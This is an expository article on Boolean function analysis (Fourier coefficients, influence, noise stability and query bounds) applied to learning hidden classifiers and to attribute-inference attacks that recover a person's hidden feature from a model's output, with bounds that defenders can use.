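# Boolean function analysis and what black-box queries reveal about a hidden model

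## Black-box queries, Fourier coefficients and influence

The analysis of Boolean functions is a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science that studies functions whose inputs and output each take one of two values. Its main method is to rewrite such a function as a polynomial and use the coefficients to determine properties of the function. The subject has uses in complexity theory, cryptography, voting theory and machine learning. It also applies to the now common situation outside mathematics in which someone can send inputs to a system and see its yes/no answers but cannot look inside. Examples include a credit classifier behind a bank's web form and a sealed chip that answers a string of input bits with a single bit.

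We can write the system as a function f that takes n inputs x1, ..., xn, each equal to +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. For example, a classifier that works from 100 yes/no facts about an applicant is a function on 100 inputs, with 2^100 (roughly 10^30) possible applicants, too many to try them all. We call f the *hidden model* because outsiders can query it on inputs of their choice but can't see its internal structure. Bun (2022), in *BLR Test, Influence*, uses the older name "black box" for the same arrangement.

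### Aims and kinds of access

Success depends on the querier's goal. Someone who knows most of a patient's features may want to learn a missing one, which the model's answer may reveal. A competitor may want the function itself, or a copy that agrees with it on nearly every input. A regulator may need only one property, such as whether the answer ever changes when a single protected feature changes. These goals can require very different numbers of queries. Checking a property may take only a few queries even when copying the model would take too many to be feasible, and a copy that is 99% accurate may still be wrong about a particular patient.

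How hard it is to learn about f also depends on the form of access. A *random example* is an input drawn at random, shown together with its output. A *chosen query* is an input that the querier picks, and the model returns its output. Learning theorists call this a membership query, because the output shows whether the input belongs to the set on which f answers yes. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced a more restricted form, the *statistical query*. The querier specifies a yes/no test on an input and its output, along with a tolerance τ, and receives the probability that a random example passes the test, correct to within τ. The querier never sees individual examples. A company that publishes only aggregate figures about its model's decisions gives roughly this kind of access. Anyone who has random examples can answer a statistical query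 by averaging over on the order of log(1/δ)/τ² of them, where δ is the tolerable chance of failure. Statistical queries cannot always replace random examples, as the case of parities will show.

The effect of the form of access is easiest to see with a *junta*, a function f that depends on only k of its n variables. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares learning juntas from chosen queries and from uniform random examples. With chosen queries, the querier starts from two inputs that give different outputs, changes one of them in half of the positions where they differ, and queries the result. The new output must differ from one of the original two, so the querier keeps the pair with different outputs and repeats. After about log2(n) queries, or about ten for n = 1000, the pair differs in only one position, and f must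 depend on that variable. Finding all k relevant variables and then tabulating f on them takes time polynomial in n and 2^k. From uniform random examples, the fastest method that Servedio reports takes time of about n^(0.6k). For n = 1000 and k = 10, that is about 10^18 steps, while the query method needs only a modest search and a table of 1,024 rows.

### The Fourier expansion

Every definition from here on assumes that the inputs xi are independent fair coin flips.

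Take the majority function on three inputs, M(x), which returns whichever sign appears at least twice. As a polynomial it is

M(x) = ½·x1 + ½·x2 + ½·x3 − ½·x1x2x3.

One can check the formula on an input such as (+1, +1, −1), where the four terms are ½, ½, −½ and +½ and sum to 1. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, derive the formula by interpolation. For each of the eight inputs, they write a polynomial that equals M at that input and 0 at the other seven; for (−1, +1, −1) it is M(−1, +1, −1) · (1−x1)/2 · (1+x2)/2 · (1−x3)/2. Adding the eight polynomials gives M. No variable appears squared, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1.

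The same procedure works for any function on n inputs. Write x^S for the product of the inputs in a set S. Such a product is a *parity*: it equals +1 if an even number of the inputs in S are −1, and −1 otherwise. The *Fourier expansion* of f is

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·x^S,

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S, including the empty set, whose parity is the constant 1. The numbers f̂(S) are the *Fourier coefficients*, and the full list of them is the *spectrum*. There is only one such expansion for each f, since the 2^n parities span a space of functions that itself has dimension 2^n.

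A coefficient has a direct meaning, which comes from the assumption about the inputs. Multiply two different parities together. Inputs that occur in both cancel, and at least one input that occurs in only one of them remains. That input is an independent fair coin, so the product averages to zero. Multiplying f by x^S and averaging therefore removes every term of the expansion but one:

f̂(S) = E[f(x)·x^S].

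A Fourier coefficient is the correlation between f and a parity, and it equals 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. Three-bit majority agrees with x1 on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient is (6−2)/8 = ½. It agrees with x1x2x3 only on the two unanimous inputs, so that coefficient is (2−6)/8 = −½.

Applying the same cancellation to f(x)·f(x), which is always 1, shows that the squares of all the coefficients sum to 1. This is *Parseval's identity*. For majority, the sum is 4 × ¼. Because the squares are also non-negative, they can be treated as a probability distribution over sets of inputs. Majority has weight ¾ on single inputs and ¼ on the triple. (O'Donnell and Tan's notes mistakenly print ½ for both, but three squared coefficients of ¼ make ¾.) The coefficient on the empty set is the average output, which is zero for majority, and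 the squares of all the other coefficients add up to the variance.

Real inputs are rarely uniform and independent. Suppose x1 records whether an applicant owns a car and x2 whether the applicant pays for car insurance, and suppose the two always match. Then x1x2 is always +1, the parities x1 and x2 are the same function in practice, and no example could distinguish a model that uses x1 from one that uses x2. Servedio notes that many results for uniform inputs have analogues for other product distributions, in which the inputs are biased but still independent. Dependence between inputs is harder to handle. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a function with a simple spectrum under one distribution may not have one under another.

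### Influence

The *influence* of input i is the probability, over a random x, that flipping xᵢ alone changes the output. In the majority function on three inputs, an input decides the output exactly when the other two disagree. This happens half the time, so each input has influence ½.

Influence also has a formula in the coefficients. Let x' be x with input i flipped. The quantity (f(x) − f(x'))/2 is ±1 when the flip matters and 0 when it does not, so the average of its square is the influence. Flipping xi reverses the sign of every parity that contains i and leaves the rest alone. The difference therefore keeps only the terms whose sets contain i, and Parseval's identity turns the average square into a sum:

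Inf_i(f) = Σ f̂(S)², over the sets S that contain i.

For majority and x1, the relevant sets are {1} and {1,2,3}, and ¼ + ¼ = ½ again.

The *total influence* is the sum of the influences of all n inputs. Each squared coefficient is counted once for every input in its set, so the total is Σ |S|·f̂(S)², the average size of a set under Parseval's distribution. For majority on three inputs, it is 3 × ½ = 3/2. Total influence is also called average sensitivity because it is the average number of single-input flips that change the output, taken over all settings of the inputs. For majority, no flip changes the output on the two unanimous settings, and exactly two of the three flips do on each of the other six, so the average is 12/8 = 3/2.

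Influences can be tiny even when every input matters. The AND of n inputs depends on all of them, but each has influence 2^(1−n), since flipping an input changes the output only if all the others are true. For a majority of n voters, each influence is close to √(2/(πn)), or 0.08 for 101 voters. The AND function also shows why the *degree* of f, the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, is a crude measure. Mittal notes in *Basic concepts in Fourier analysis* that total influence never exceeds the degree but can be far smaller. With ten inputs, AND has degree 10 and total influence of about 0.02. *Low-degree concentration* is more useful. A function is concentrated up to degree k, with error ε, if its squared coefficients on sets larger than k sum to at most ε. Because total influence is an average set size, Markov's inequality implies that this sum is at most the total influence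 divided by k.

### Noise

Influence concerns flipping one input at a time, whereas noise flips each input independently with some small probability η. We can describe the strength of the noise by the correlation r = 1 − 2η between an input and its noisy copy, where r = 1 means no noise and r = 0 means the copy is unrelated to the original.

The *noise operator* replaces f(x) by the average of f over noisy copies of x. Noise scales the average value of each input by r, so the operator multiplies f̂(S) by r^|S| and shrinks the coefficients of larger sets more. For three-input majority with 10% flips (r = 0.8), the averaged output is 0.944 at (+1, +1, +1) and 0.656 at (+1, +1, −1). The average is closer to f(x) when noise is less likely to change the function's output.

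*Noise stability* is the average of f(x)·f(y), where x is random and y is a copy of x with each bit flipped independently with probability η. It equals Σ r^|S|·f̂(S)², where r = 1 − 2η. For three-bit majority, this is (3/4)r + (1/4)r^3. *Noise sensitivity* is the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ, which equals ½ minus half the stability. At η = 10%, majority has stability 0.728 and sensitivity 0.136. When η is very small, two flips at once are rare, so noise sensitivity is close to η times the total influence. At η = 1%, majority's sensitivity is 0.01485 and the approximation gives 0.015.

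The table sets majority beside two extreme functions on the same three inputs.

| Function | Nonzero coefficients | Influences | Total influence | Noise stability | Noise sensitivity at 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | r | 0.100 |
| Majority | ½, ½, ½, −½ | ½, ½, ½ | 3/2 | (3/4)r + (1/4)r^3 | 0.136 |
| Parity x1x2x3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | r^3 | 0.244 |

Mittal uses the two extremes to criticize influence as a measure. The input x1 has influence 1 in both functions, but it determines the output of the first and gives no information about the output of the parity unless one also knows x2 and x3. Noise reveals this difference. A variant called stable influence accounts for it by giving less weight to terms with many inputs.

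### What one number costs

All of these quantities are averages over random inputs, so estimating them takes few samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent samples that lie in an interval of length L misses the true mean by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²/L²).

To estimate a coefficient, one multiplies the output of each random example by the parity x^S of its input and averages the products. These products are ±1, so L = 2. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the inequality requires 738 examples. The number of inputs n does not appear in the calculation, so 738 examples are enough whether the function has ten inputs or ten thousand. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many examples, about 74,000.

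One can estimate the influence of xi by querying random inputs, querying each again with xi flipped, and recording whether the output changed. Each recorded value is 0 or 1, so L = 1, and about 185 pairs of chosen queries suffice for the same accuracy and confidence. Noise sensitivity takes the same number of pairs. Total influence is harder to estimate. Flipping a random position each time estimates the average influence, and with n = 100 an error of 0.1 in the average is an error of 10 in the total.

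Random examples almost never supply such pairs, because two random inputs of length 100 differ in exactly one position with probability 100/2^100. The pairs aren't needed for *monotone* functions, in which changing an input from −1 to +1 can never change the output from +1 to −1. O'Donnell and Tan prove that the influence of input i on a monotone function equals the coefficient on the single input xi, so the 740 random examples are enough. Majority is monotone, and its influence and coefficient are both ½ for each input.

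Some properties can be tested with even fewer queries. Confirming with certainty that a black box computes a parity would take all 2^n queries, Bun observes, since the function might differ from a parity at a single input. An approximate test, devised by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld around 1990, takes three queries per round. The querier picks random inputs x and y, multiplies them position by position to get a third input z, and checks whether f(x)·f(y) = f(z). A true parity always passes. Any function f passes with probability ½ + ½·Σ f̂(S)³. Parseval's identity implies that the sum of cubes is at most the largest coefficient, so a function that passes with probability 1−ε has a coefficient of at least 1−2ε and agrees with some parity on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs. Majority on three inputs passes with probability 5/8. If f differs from every parity on at least 10% of inputs, it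 fails each round with probability at least 0.1, so 29 rounds, or 87 queries, detect this with probability above 95%. The test does not identify the nearest parity.

### Finding the coefficients that matter

Estimating one coefficient takes 740 examples, and a function of n variables has 2^n coefficients. The same examples can be reused for every coefficient, and the number needed to estimate all of them accurately at once grows only with the logarithm of how many there are. For n = 100, about 14,600 random examples are enough to estimate all 2^100 coefficients to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The obstacle is computing 2^100 averages, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion per second.

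Parseval's identity implies that at most 100 of the 10^30 coefficients can have an absolute value of 0.1 or more. Two methods narrow the search. The low-degree algorithm estimates only the coefficients on small sets, which is enough if f has low-degree concentration. Heavy-coefficient search uses chosen queries to measure the total squared weight of groups of coefficients and discards the groups with little weight. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that measuring one group's weight to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries.

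Neither method helps if no coefficient stands out. The AND of two inputs has four coefficients, all of size ½. If we split 100 inputs into 50 pairs and multiply the ANDs of the pairs together, the resulting function has 2^100 coefficients, all of size 2^(−50). These are far too small for sampling to distinguish from zero, even though the function's formula fits on one line.

### Bounds in two directions

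An algorithm proves an upper bound on the number of queries a task takes, while a lower bound proves that no method can do the task with fewer than a certain number. Someone who wants to copy or audit a model needs an algorithm, but someone who wants to protect it needs a lower bound, because the failure of one attack is little evidence that another will fail.

Suppose that f is known to be a parity of n inputs, and the querier wants to find the set S of inputs it depends on. If the querier can choose the inputs, n queries are enough. Each query sets one input to −1 and the rest to +1, and the output is −1 exactly when that input belongs to S. No method can always succeed with fewer queries, because each answer gives at most one bit and there are 2^n possible sets. Random examples work almost as well. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, where the unknowns are whether each input belongs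 to S. For n = 100, 110 random examples determine S more than 999 times in 1,000.

Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can do the same task with statistical queries, and Zhao explains why using Parseval's identity. If f is the parity on S and the querier asks for its correlation with some function q whose values lie between −1 and +1, the true answer is q's own coefficient on S. The squares of q's coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can reach the tolerance τ. For every other candidate, "zero" is an accurate enough reply, so that reply rules out at most 1/τ² of the 2^n candidates. The querier therefore needs about 2^n·τ² queries. With n = 100 and τ = 0.01, that is about 10^26 queries, whereas 110 raw examples are enough to reveal the parity. Zhao's calculation covers only correlation queries, and the general theorem takes more work, but the conclusion is the same.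 A defender who relies on such a bound has to be sure that queriers only ever receive averages.

Lower bounds also differ in what they measure. Some are based on information, like the one-bit-per-answer argument, and hold even against unlimited computing power. Others are based on running time, and Servedio explains that these rest on unproved assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. The distinction matters because having enough data doesn't guarantee a fast way to learn from it. For example, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any function that a polynomial-size circuit computes, but the general method searches through exponentially many circuits.

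Often an upper bound on the running time is known, but a lower bound is only suspected. If a constant fraction of the labels in the parity problem are wrong at random, the linear equations contradict one another, and the best algorithm that Servedio and Zhao describe takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). Servedio reports a common belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but nobody had proved it. Likewise, n^(0.6k) is the running time of the best known algorithm for juntas, and no theorem rules out a faster one.

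## Inferring a hidden input feature from a model's output

An attacker may query a hidden model only to learn one fact about one person. Suppose a bank's model has refused someone a loan. The attacker knows about the refusal and every feature of the applicant except one, such as whether the applicant has a chronic illness, and can send chosen queries to the same model. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2016), in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, brought influence into the study of this problem and called the attack *model inversion*. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, call it *attribute inference* and use *model inversion* for attacks that reconstruct typical training examples, such as faces.

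### The warfarin attack and the game with two worlds

The motivating case is warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes. Published formulas predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, other medication and genotype. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues showed that such a formula can be used to infer one of its inputs from the dose. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and considered an attacker who knows a patient's stable dose, some background facts, and how common each feature value is among the patients.

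The attacker lists every complete patient record that agrees with the known facts and runs each one through the model. A record gets a high weight if its values are common and the patient's real dose is likely given the dose the model predicts for that record. The attacker then adds up the weights for each possible genotype and picks the one with the largest total. The attack found the right genotype for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for guessing without the model. A regression trained directly to predict the genotype did only about five percentage points better than the attack.

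The 58% is hard to interpret without the 36%, which anyone could have reached without the model. Wu and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition, modelled on the two-world games that cryptographers use. In both worlds, a person is drawn at random, and an attacker gets some side information and guesses the person's hidden feature. The attacker may query the model before guessing in only one of the worlds. The *advantage* is the difference between the two probabilities of a right guess. A model has leakage of at most ε if, for every attacker with the model, some attacker without it has a probability of guessing right that comes within ε.

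Both attackers have unlimited computing power, so upper bounds on the advantage in this game are information-theoretic and hold however fast computers become.

Some choices in the definition affect the measured advantage. Wu and colleagues average over people instead of looking at the worst-affected individual, because a model is supposed to convey something about its inputs and will always reveal a lot about somebody. The general definition averages over the people in the training data, which can give a different figure from averaging over the population. The side information may also differ between the worlds. In the warfarin version, only the attacker with the model learns the patient's dose, so the advantage measures the joint effect of disclosing the dose and releasing the model. Wu and colleagues leave it to context how large an advantage must be to count as a privacy breach.

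### Two queries and one missing feature

The game has an exact solution for Boolean models. Suppose the n features are independent fair coin flips, and the attacker knows the output y = f(x) and every feature except xi. Without the model, any guess about xi is right with probability ½, which is the baseline.

To infer xi, the attacker fills in the known features, queries the model once with xi = −1 and once with xi = +1, and compares the answers with y. If the answers differ, the query whose answer matches y has the true value of xi. If they are the same, the attacker guesses +1. With three-bit majority, an attacker who knows that x2 = +1, x3 = −1 and y = −1 gets the answers −1 and +1, and concludes that x1 = −1. If x2 and x3 had both been +1, both answers would have been +1 and the attacker would have learned nothing about x1.

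The two answers differ exactly when flipping xi changes the output, which happens with probability Inf_i(f). The attacker is then certain to be right. In all other cases the guess is right half the time. The probability of success is therefore

Inf_i(f) + ½·(1 − Inf_i(f)) = ½ + ½·Inf_i(f),

and the advantage is half the influence. No other attack can do better. When the flip doesn't matter, y is the same for both values of xi, so xi is still a fair coin given everything the attacker knows.

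The result doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so two models that compute the same function leak equally. A model's owner can also use the result to test for leakage before release with few queries. The 185 pairs of queries that estimate an influence to within 0.1 also estimate the advantage to within 0.05.

This explains why differential privacy is an awkward defence against model inversion. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of the trained model. Wu (2016), in *A Study of Stability in Data Privacy*, imagines that we are given a perfect model without using any training data. The model would satisfy differential privacy completely, yet an attacker could invert it just as well. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues stopped the attack with very strong differential privacy, but only by making the model worse. In their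 simulated clinical trials, the noisy models raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1.26 compared with standard fixed dosing.

The formula also applies to *secure multiparty computation*, in which two parties jointly compute a function f(x, w) of their private inputs x and w and learn only the output. That output can still leak information about a private input. Wu and colleagues point out that if Bob, who holds w, knows all but one bit of Alice's input x, his advantage in guessing that bit is determined by the bit's influence on f with w fixed.

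The attacker's advantage is largest for parity, where each feature has influence 1, so the advantage is ½ and the attacker is always right. For a majority of n features, the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 101 features it is 0.04, so the attacker is right 54% of the time. For an AND or OR of n features, each feature has influence 2^(1−n), so the advantage is 2^(−n), or about one in a million for n = 20.

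No model in which every feature has some effect is harder to invert than OR. If a feature xi has any effect, there are two inputs that differ only in xi and get different outputs. These are 2 of the 2^n inputs, so the influence of xi is at least 2^(1−n). Wu and colleagues prove that all n influences equal this minimum if and only if f is constant except at one point. (Such functions come up again as locks on circuits.) AND and OR are the only monotone examples.

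One direction is immediate because the exceptional point forms one sensitive pair with each of its n neighbours. For the other direction, we assume that each feature has exactly one sensitive pair and split the inputs into two halves by the value of x1. The pair for x2 lies in one half. Every other feature must also matter in that half, because if one didn't, flipping it in both inputs of x2's pair would give x2 a second sensitive pair. So the sensitive pairs for x2, ..., xn are all in the same half, and the other half is constant. Repeating the argument inside the non-constant half leaves a single exceptional point. Since x1 has only one sensitive pair, the constant half must have the same output as the non-exceptional points in the other half.

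The theorem offers limited reassurance. A bank has little use for a model that gives the same answer to all but one of a million possible applicants. The theorem also describes only an average over applicants, and the output alone reveals every feature of the one applicant who gets a different answer.

### Errors in the known features

Attackers rarely know all the other features exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore give the attacker a noisy copy z of these features, in which each feature is wrong independently with probability η. As before, r = 1 − 2η is the correlation between a feature and its copy. The output y is still the model's exact output on the true features.

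We need a quantity that records the direction of an effect as well as whether there is one. Let

D(x) = (f(x with xi = +1) − f(x with xi = −1))/2.

D(x) is +1 if the output would follow xi, −1 if it would be the opposite of xi, and 0 if xi makes no difference. It depends only on the other features. The influence of xi is the average of D(x)². The *stable influence* is the average of D(x)·D(z), where z is the noisy copy, and in terms of the Fourier coefficients it is

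Σ r^(|S|−1)·f̂(S)², over the sets S that contain i.

This is the formula for influence with an extra factor of r for each of the other features in the set. The two quantities are equal when r = 1.

Suppose the attacker runs the same two queries as before, but with z in place of the true features. Wu and colleagues prove that the advantage is now half the stable influence. If xi matters at both x and z and acts in the same direction, the guess is right. If it acts in opposite directions, the guess is wrong. If it doesn't matter at z, the attacker answers +1 and is right half the time. If it matters at z but not at x, the output carries no information about xi, and the guess is again right half the time. The advantage is therefore half the difference between the probability that the directions match and the probability that they are opposite. This difference is the average of D(x)·D(z).

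For x1 in three-bit majority, D(x) = ½ − ½·x2x3, so the stable influence is ¼ + ¼·r². If each known feature is wrong 10% of the time, the stable influence is 0.41, and the advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.205.

The attacker's advantage falls much more for parity. Suppose the function is the parity of 21 features and the attacker has each of the 20 known ones right with probability 0.95, so that r = 0.9. The stable influence is 0.9^20, or 0.12, so the advantage drops from 0.5 to 0.06, and the attacker is right 56% of the time instead of every time. The attacker has one of the 20 features wrong on average, and each error reverses the guess, so the guess is right only if the number of errors is even.

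Wu and colleagues call this *invertibility interference*, because the influential features interfere with one another once the attacker is unsure of them. They prove more generally that if t features each have influence 1, then no feature's stable influence is more than r^(t−1) times its ordinary influence. Flipping any of the t features always reverses the output, so f is the product of those features and a function of the rest. Every set with a nonzero coefficient therefore contains all t features, and its contribution to stable influence is multiplied by at most r^(t−1). Wu and colleagues leave open what happens when the influences are only close to 1.

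### Whether the two-query attack is nearly optimal

The two-query attack is optimal without noise, but Wu and colleagues use OR to show that a better attack can exist when there is noise. OR returns false only when every feature is false, so that output reveals the hidden feature however unreliable the attacker's copy of the features is. An attacker who uses this fact keeps the full advantage of 2^(−n). The two-query attack's advantage is smaller by a factor of ((1+r)/2)^(n−1), the probability that all n−1 copied features are right. (The paper incorrectly gives this factor as r^(n−1).) Since both advantages are negligible for large n, Wu and colleagues ask whether the gap between the two-query attack and the best attack always vanishes as n grows. Wu repeats the question in his thesis but doesn't answer it.

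The answer is no, and a short calculation is enough to show it.

Fix the noisy copy z that the attacker sees. Let p₊ be the probability, given z, that the model would output +1 if xi were +1, and let p₋ be the same probability if xi were −1. Since xi is a fair coin and independent of z, the chance that xi = +1 and the output is +1 is ½·p₊, and similarly for the other combinations. An attacker who sees the output +1 should guess the value of xi with the larger p, which contributes ½·max(p₊, p₋) to the probability of being right. An attacker who sees −1 should guess the value with the smaller p, which contributes ½·(1 − min(p₊, p₋)). The sum is

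½ + ½·|p₊ − p₋|.

The difference p₊ − p₋ is the average of D(x) given z. That is the noise operator applied to D, which we can write as TD(z). Averaging over z gives

best possible advantage = ½·E|TD(z)|.

The best attacker guesses that xi = y when TD(z) is positive and that xi = −y when it is negative. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so E|TD(z)| ≤ E|D(x)| = Inf_i(f). Errors in the known features therefore never help the attacker, and half the influence is still an upper bound.

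Let P(x) be the product of the inputs other than xi, and let f(x) = xi when P(x) = +1 and f(x) = +1 otherwise. Then D(x) = (1 + P(x))/2, which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the influence of xi is ½.

- *The two-query attack.* The stable influence is the average of (1 + P(x))(1 + P(z))/4, which is (1 + r^(n−1))/4. The advantage is (1 + r^(n−1))/8, and it tends to 1/8 as n grows, for any fixed r below 1.
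- *The best attack.* TD(z) = (1 + r^(n−1)·P(z))/2. This is never negative and its average is ½, so the best possible advantage is ¼ for every n.

The gap tends to 1/8. Since TD(z) is never negative, the best attacker ignores the known features and guesses that xi equals the output. When P = +1, this guess is always right. When P = −1, the output is always +1 and the guess is right half the time. The attacker is therefore right with probability ¾, an advantage of ¼. The two-query attack does worse because it can answer +1 even when the output is −1, which happens only if xi = −1. It makes this mistake when the attacker's noisy copy has the wrong product, so both queries return +1.

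The same argument works for any feature that pushes the output in only one direction. D is then never negative (or never positive), so the absolute value in the formula has no effect and the best advantage is exactly half the influence at any noise level. In a monotone model, this applies to every feature. No interference protects people in such a model, so an attacker who guesses that the feature agrees with the output does as well on average as one who knows everything else about the person. The first attacker doesn't need to query the model. An attacker who makes the two queries also learns which guesses are certain, if the known features are right.

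The table compares four models with 21 features, when each known feature is wrong 5% of the time.

| Model | Advantage with no errors | Two-query attack with errors | Best attack with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.500 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Majority | 0.088 | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| OR | 5 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−7 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| xi if the other inputs multiply to +1, otherwise +1 | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.250 |

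Stable influence still gives the defender a bound, though a weaker one. *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions* (Weinberger and Shayevitz, 2018) uses the identity that a function's noise stability at correlation r is its mean square after noise of correlation √r. Applying that noise again gives noise of correlation r and can't increase the mean square, so the average of |TD(z)| is at most the square root of the stable influence. If the stable influence is 0.01, the two-query attack has an advantage of 0.005, and no attack has an advantage of more than half the square root, which is 0.05. In the counterexample, the stable influence tends to ¼, so half its square root also tends to ¼, which is the best attacker's advantage. The square-root bound therefore can't be improved in general.

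The best attack uses TD(z), an average over all 2^(n−1) settings of the other features. An attacker who knows the error rate can estimate it by sampling instead of computing it in full. For each sample, the attacker takes z, flips each known feature with probability η, and queries the model with both values of xi. With 740 samples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that mistakes about the sign of TD(z) reduce the advantage by at most about 0.02, regardless of the number of features. This near-optimal attack takes about 1,500 queries instead of two.

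Weinberger and Shayevitz study the closely related problem of predicting f(x) itself from a noisy copy of x. The best prediction is the sign of Tf at the noisy copy, and they call f *self-predicting* if this is the same as applying f to the copy. Parities are self-predicting at every noise level, and so is majority on an odd number of inputs. When xi has influence 1, f(x) = xi·g(x) for some function g of the other features, so guessing xi from y is the same as predicting g. The two-query attack is then optimal exactly when g is self-predicting, and otherwise its error rate is at most twice the minimum. At noise rates such as 5%, the share of functions on n inputs that are self-predicting shrinks doubly exponentially with n.

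The difference between a function and its best noisy predictor also affects machine learning. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in most language models, on inputs with randomly flipped bits. The networks recovered majorities on an odd number of inputs and, less reliably, parities. On random juntas, they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible but typically failed to learn the original function. Peters, Deng and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the best noisy predictor usually being a simpler function.

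A defender can also add noise on the model's side. Jin and colleagues consider an attacker who, much as in the noiseless game, sees a person's result and knows every feature except the hidden one, which here is a number. Their defence runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returns the most common answer. On one classification task, this widened the median range of hidden values consistent with an answer from 23.50 to 29.96. They prove that the answer gives almost no help in telling apart two inputs in the same neighbourhood when the smoothed model provably gives the same answer throughout it.

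In the Boolean setting, though, the smoothed model is the sign of Tf, which for a self-predicting function is f itself. Smoothing with random bit flips would therefore leave parity, the easiest model to invert, unchanged. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, because every input to a parity has a neighbour that gets a different answer.

### Reading a hidden input through noise

In the game above, the attacker gets one noisy copy of the known features and can't improve it. An attacker who could take several independent readings of each feature would do better. For the parity of 21 features, taking the majority of three readings of each known feature reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises the advantage from 0.06 to 0.37. With five readings each, the advantage is 0.48.

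Theorists have studied how many readings are needed in general, using a model that reverses the roles of the function and the input. The function f is fully known, and the input x is hidden. Each query returns one bit of x, flipped with a fixed probability p below ½, and the algorithm can read the same bit repeatedly, with independent noise each time. It must compute f(x) with error probability at most 1/3. Reading each of the n bits on the order of log n times is always enough, because the majority votes for all n bits are then likely to be correct simultaneously.

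Gu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, proved that some functions need that many. If the total influence of f is at least a constant fraction of n, any algorithm needs on the order of n log n noisy reads to compute f. They asked whether every function needs at least on the order of I log I reads, where I is its total influence. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, proved this for every Boolean function and every fixed p, with a constant that depends only on p. No better bound in terms of total influence alone is possible, since a parity of I inputs can be computed with on the order of I log I reads.

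Total influence is the right measure here because it averages over all inputs. When all n bits are false, flipping any one of them changes their OR, yet an algorithm that chooses its reads adaptively can compute OR with only on the order of n reads. OR's total influence is close to zero, so the theorem correctly does not require n log n reads. However, the theorem's bound can also be far too low. The majority of n bits has a total influence of only about 0.8·√n, but computing it takes on the order of n log n reads. The 2026 paper derives that figure from a stronger theorem, which uses the most sensitive parts of the function instead of an average over all inputs.

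In these results the model is public and the algorithm reads the person's data, so they don't bound the number of queries to a hidden model. They do apply to inversion in one case, where again f(x) = xi·g(x) and g ignores xi. An attacker who knows y and determines xi has also determined g(x), so the attacker needs at least as many noisy reads of the other features as it takes to compute g. If g has total influence of order n, as parity does, the attacker needs at least on the order of n log n reads. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so a hospital with 21 features per patient can't use it to calculate how many leaked readings would be too many.

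### Correlated features

The formulas for the advantage so far assume that the input bits are independent and uniformly random. Correlation and bias change both the baseline and the probability that flipping a bit changes the output.

The noiseless game still has an exact solution. Let q be the probability that the best guess of xi from a person's other features alone is wrong. If flipping xi would change the output, the two queries reduce the attacker's error from q to zero. Otherwise, the attacker learns nothing new from the output. The advantage is therefore the average over real people of a quantity that equals q when flipping xi changes the output and 0 when it doesn't. With fair and independent features, q is always ½, so the advantage is again half the influence.

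When features are correlated, influence computed on uniform inputs can overstate or understate how much the output reveals about a hidden feature. If car ownership and car insurance always match, an attacker who knows that someone has insurance learns nothing new about car ownership from the model, even if the model is a parity and every influence is 1. For a model that returns yes only if a patient has all of ten symptoms, the advantage on uniform inputs is 2^(−10), about 0.001. But at a clinic where every patient has the first nine symptoms and half have the tenth, the output always reveals the tenth, and the advantage is ½.

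Rare features cause a different problem, because the advantage can understate how much the model reveals about them. Suppose 5% of patients carry a genetic marker, independently of everything else. An attacker without the model guesses "no" for everyone and is right 95% of the time. An attacker with a parity model is always right, so the advantage is only 0.05, even though the model lets the attacker identify all of the carriers instead of none.

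Correlation can expose even a feature that the model never uses, and which therefore has zero influence. The output can't reveal anything about such a feature to an attacker who knows all the other features exactly, but an attacker who doesn't may learn something. For example, if the model uses only car insurance, and the attacker doesn't know whether the applicant has any, the output reveals both insurance and car ownership. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks on systems that explain their decisions, describes experiments by Duddu and Boutet in which race or sex was absent from both the model's input and its training data. The explanations of the model's decisions could still reveal the missing attribute through other features that served as proxies.

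Recent work therefore considers carefully which baseline to use. *SoK* calls for comparing an attack's accuracy with what an attacker could get from the attribute's frequency and from proxy features. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) counts an attack as meaningful only if it beats such a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because some attributes can be inferred without access to the model, from population frequencies or by ordinary imputation (filling in missing values from known ones). *DeSIA* (2025), which studies attacks on published aggregate statistics, replaces each person's sensitive value with a fair random draw before the attack begins. This makes the baseline a random guess again, as in the uniform game, and isolates what the published statistics disclose. It also removes the correlations between the sensitive value and everything else, which a real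 attacker would use.

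## Influence and overfitting in attacks on trained models

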